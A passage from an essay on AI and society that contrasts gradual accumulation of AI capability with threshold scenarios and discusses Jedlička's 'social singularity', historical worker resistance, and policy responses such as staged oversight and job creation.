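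Gradual accumulation could still be dangerous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because large economic gains require machines to take over almost every task, while a criminal needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

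### Resistance and the social singularity

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He says Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes each problem worse but almost none that slows it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI, demanding rules to protect their work. Jedlička expects more resistance because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better able to organize.

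He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform everywhere. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, while the Chinese government could control both the technology and the public debate about it. Within a country, people whose income depends on AI might form a political bloc against those it has displaced.

History gives more support to Jedlička's claim that people resist than to the hope that resistance works. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and his colleagues could add that the writers had influence in 2023 because studios still needed them. If so, resistance is most likely to succeed early, before AI can replace the protesters and while the harm still looks small.

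Jedlička proposes a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect the technological singularity. If enough people think it is imminent, their protests, laws or investments could redirect AI before any machine crosses a threshold. This might stop the technology, making the forecast self-defeating, or speed it up. Solomonoff had noticed the same problem with public predictions. Military races are an example of how expectations could speed up AI, since states may rush toward a threshold that doesn't exist.

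Expectations about AI could already be affecting jobs. An employer who believes AI will soon do a beginner's work has a reason not to train beginners, even if today's AI can't do that work. Employment figures can't distinguish this effect from actual automation. Jedlička makes the related point that the political effect of layoffs may depend more on whom the public blames than on what caused them.

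The concept explains how a break could happen better than it predicts one. Jedlička gives no measure of when a reaction is large enough to count and says that its timing and direction are hard to predict. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

### Preparing for one event or correcting along the way

People who expect a threshold advise doing the important work before it arrives. The first ultraintelligent machine would have to be docile from the start, as Good required, because people may not get a chance to correct it. Workers would also find it easier to win arrangements for sharing income while they can still bargain for them. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains but would sacrifice a growing share of output. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, even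 after machines can do them.

Someone who expects abilities to accumulate will put more effort into finding and correcting problems. Staged approval of medical AI would work this way, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main employment results every month. Kulveit and colleagues want similar measurements of how much influence people retain over the economy, culture and government. Such measurements help only while people can still act on them, so gradual correction also has a deadline.

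The two approaches can conflict. Someone who fears a single runaway system may want only a few closely guarded projects to have the most capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They prefer to make society more resilient, so that no one failure or attack does too much damage.

Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, would rather maintain full employment than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Jones and Tonetti write that people are likely to keep some kinds of work for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If they are right, Sperling's plan would move people toward the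 weak links, where their labour is most valuable. If machines soon learn those tasks, the new jobs would last only as long as governments chose to pay for them.
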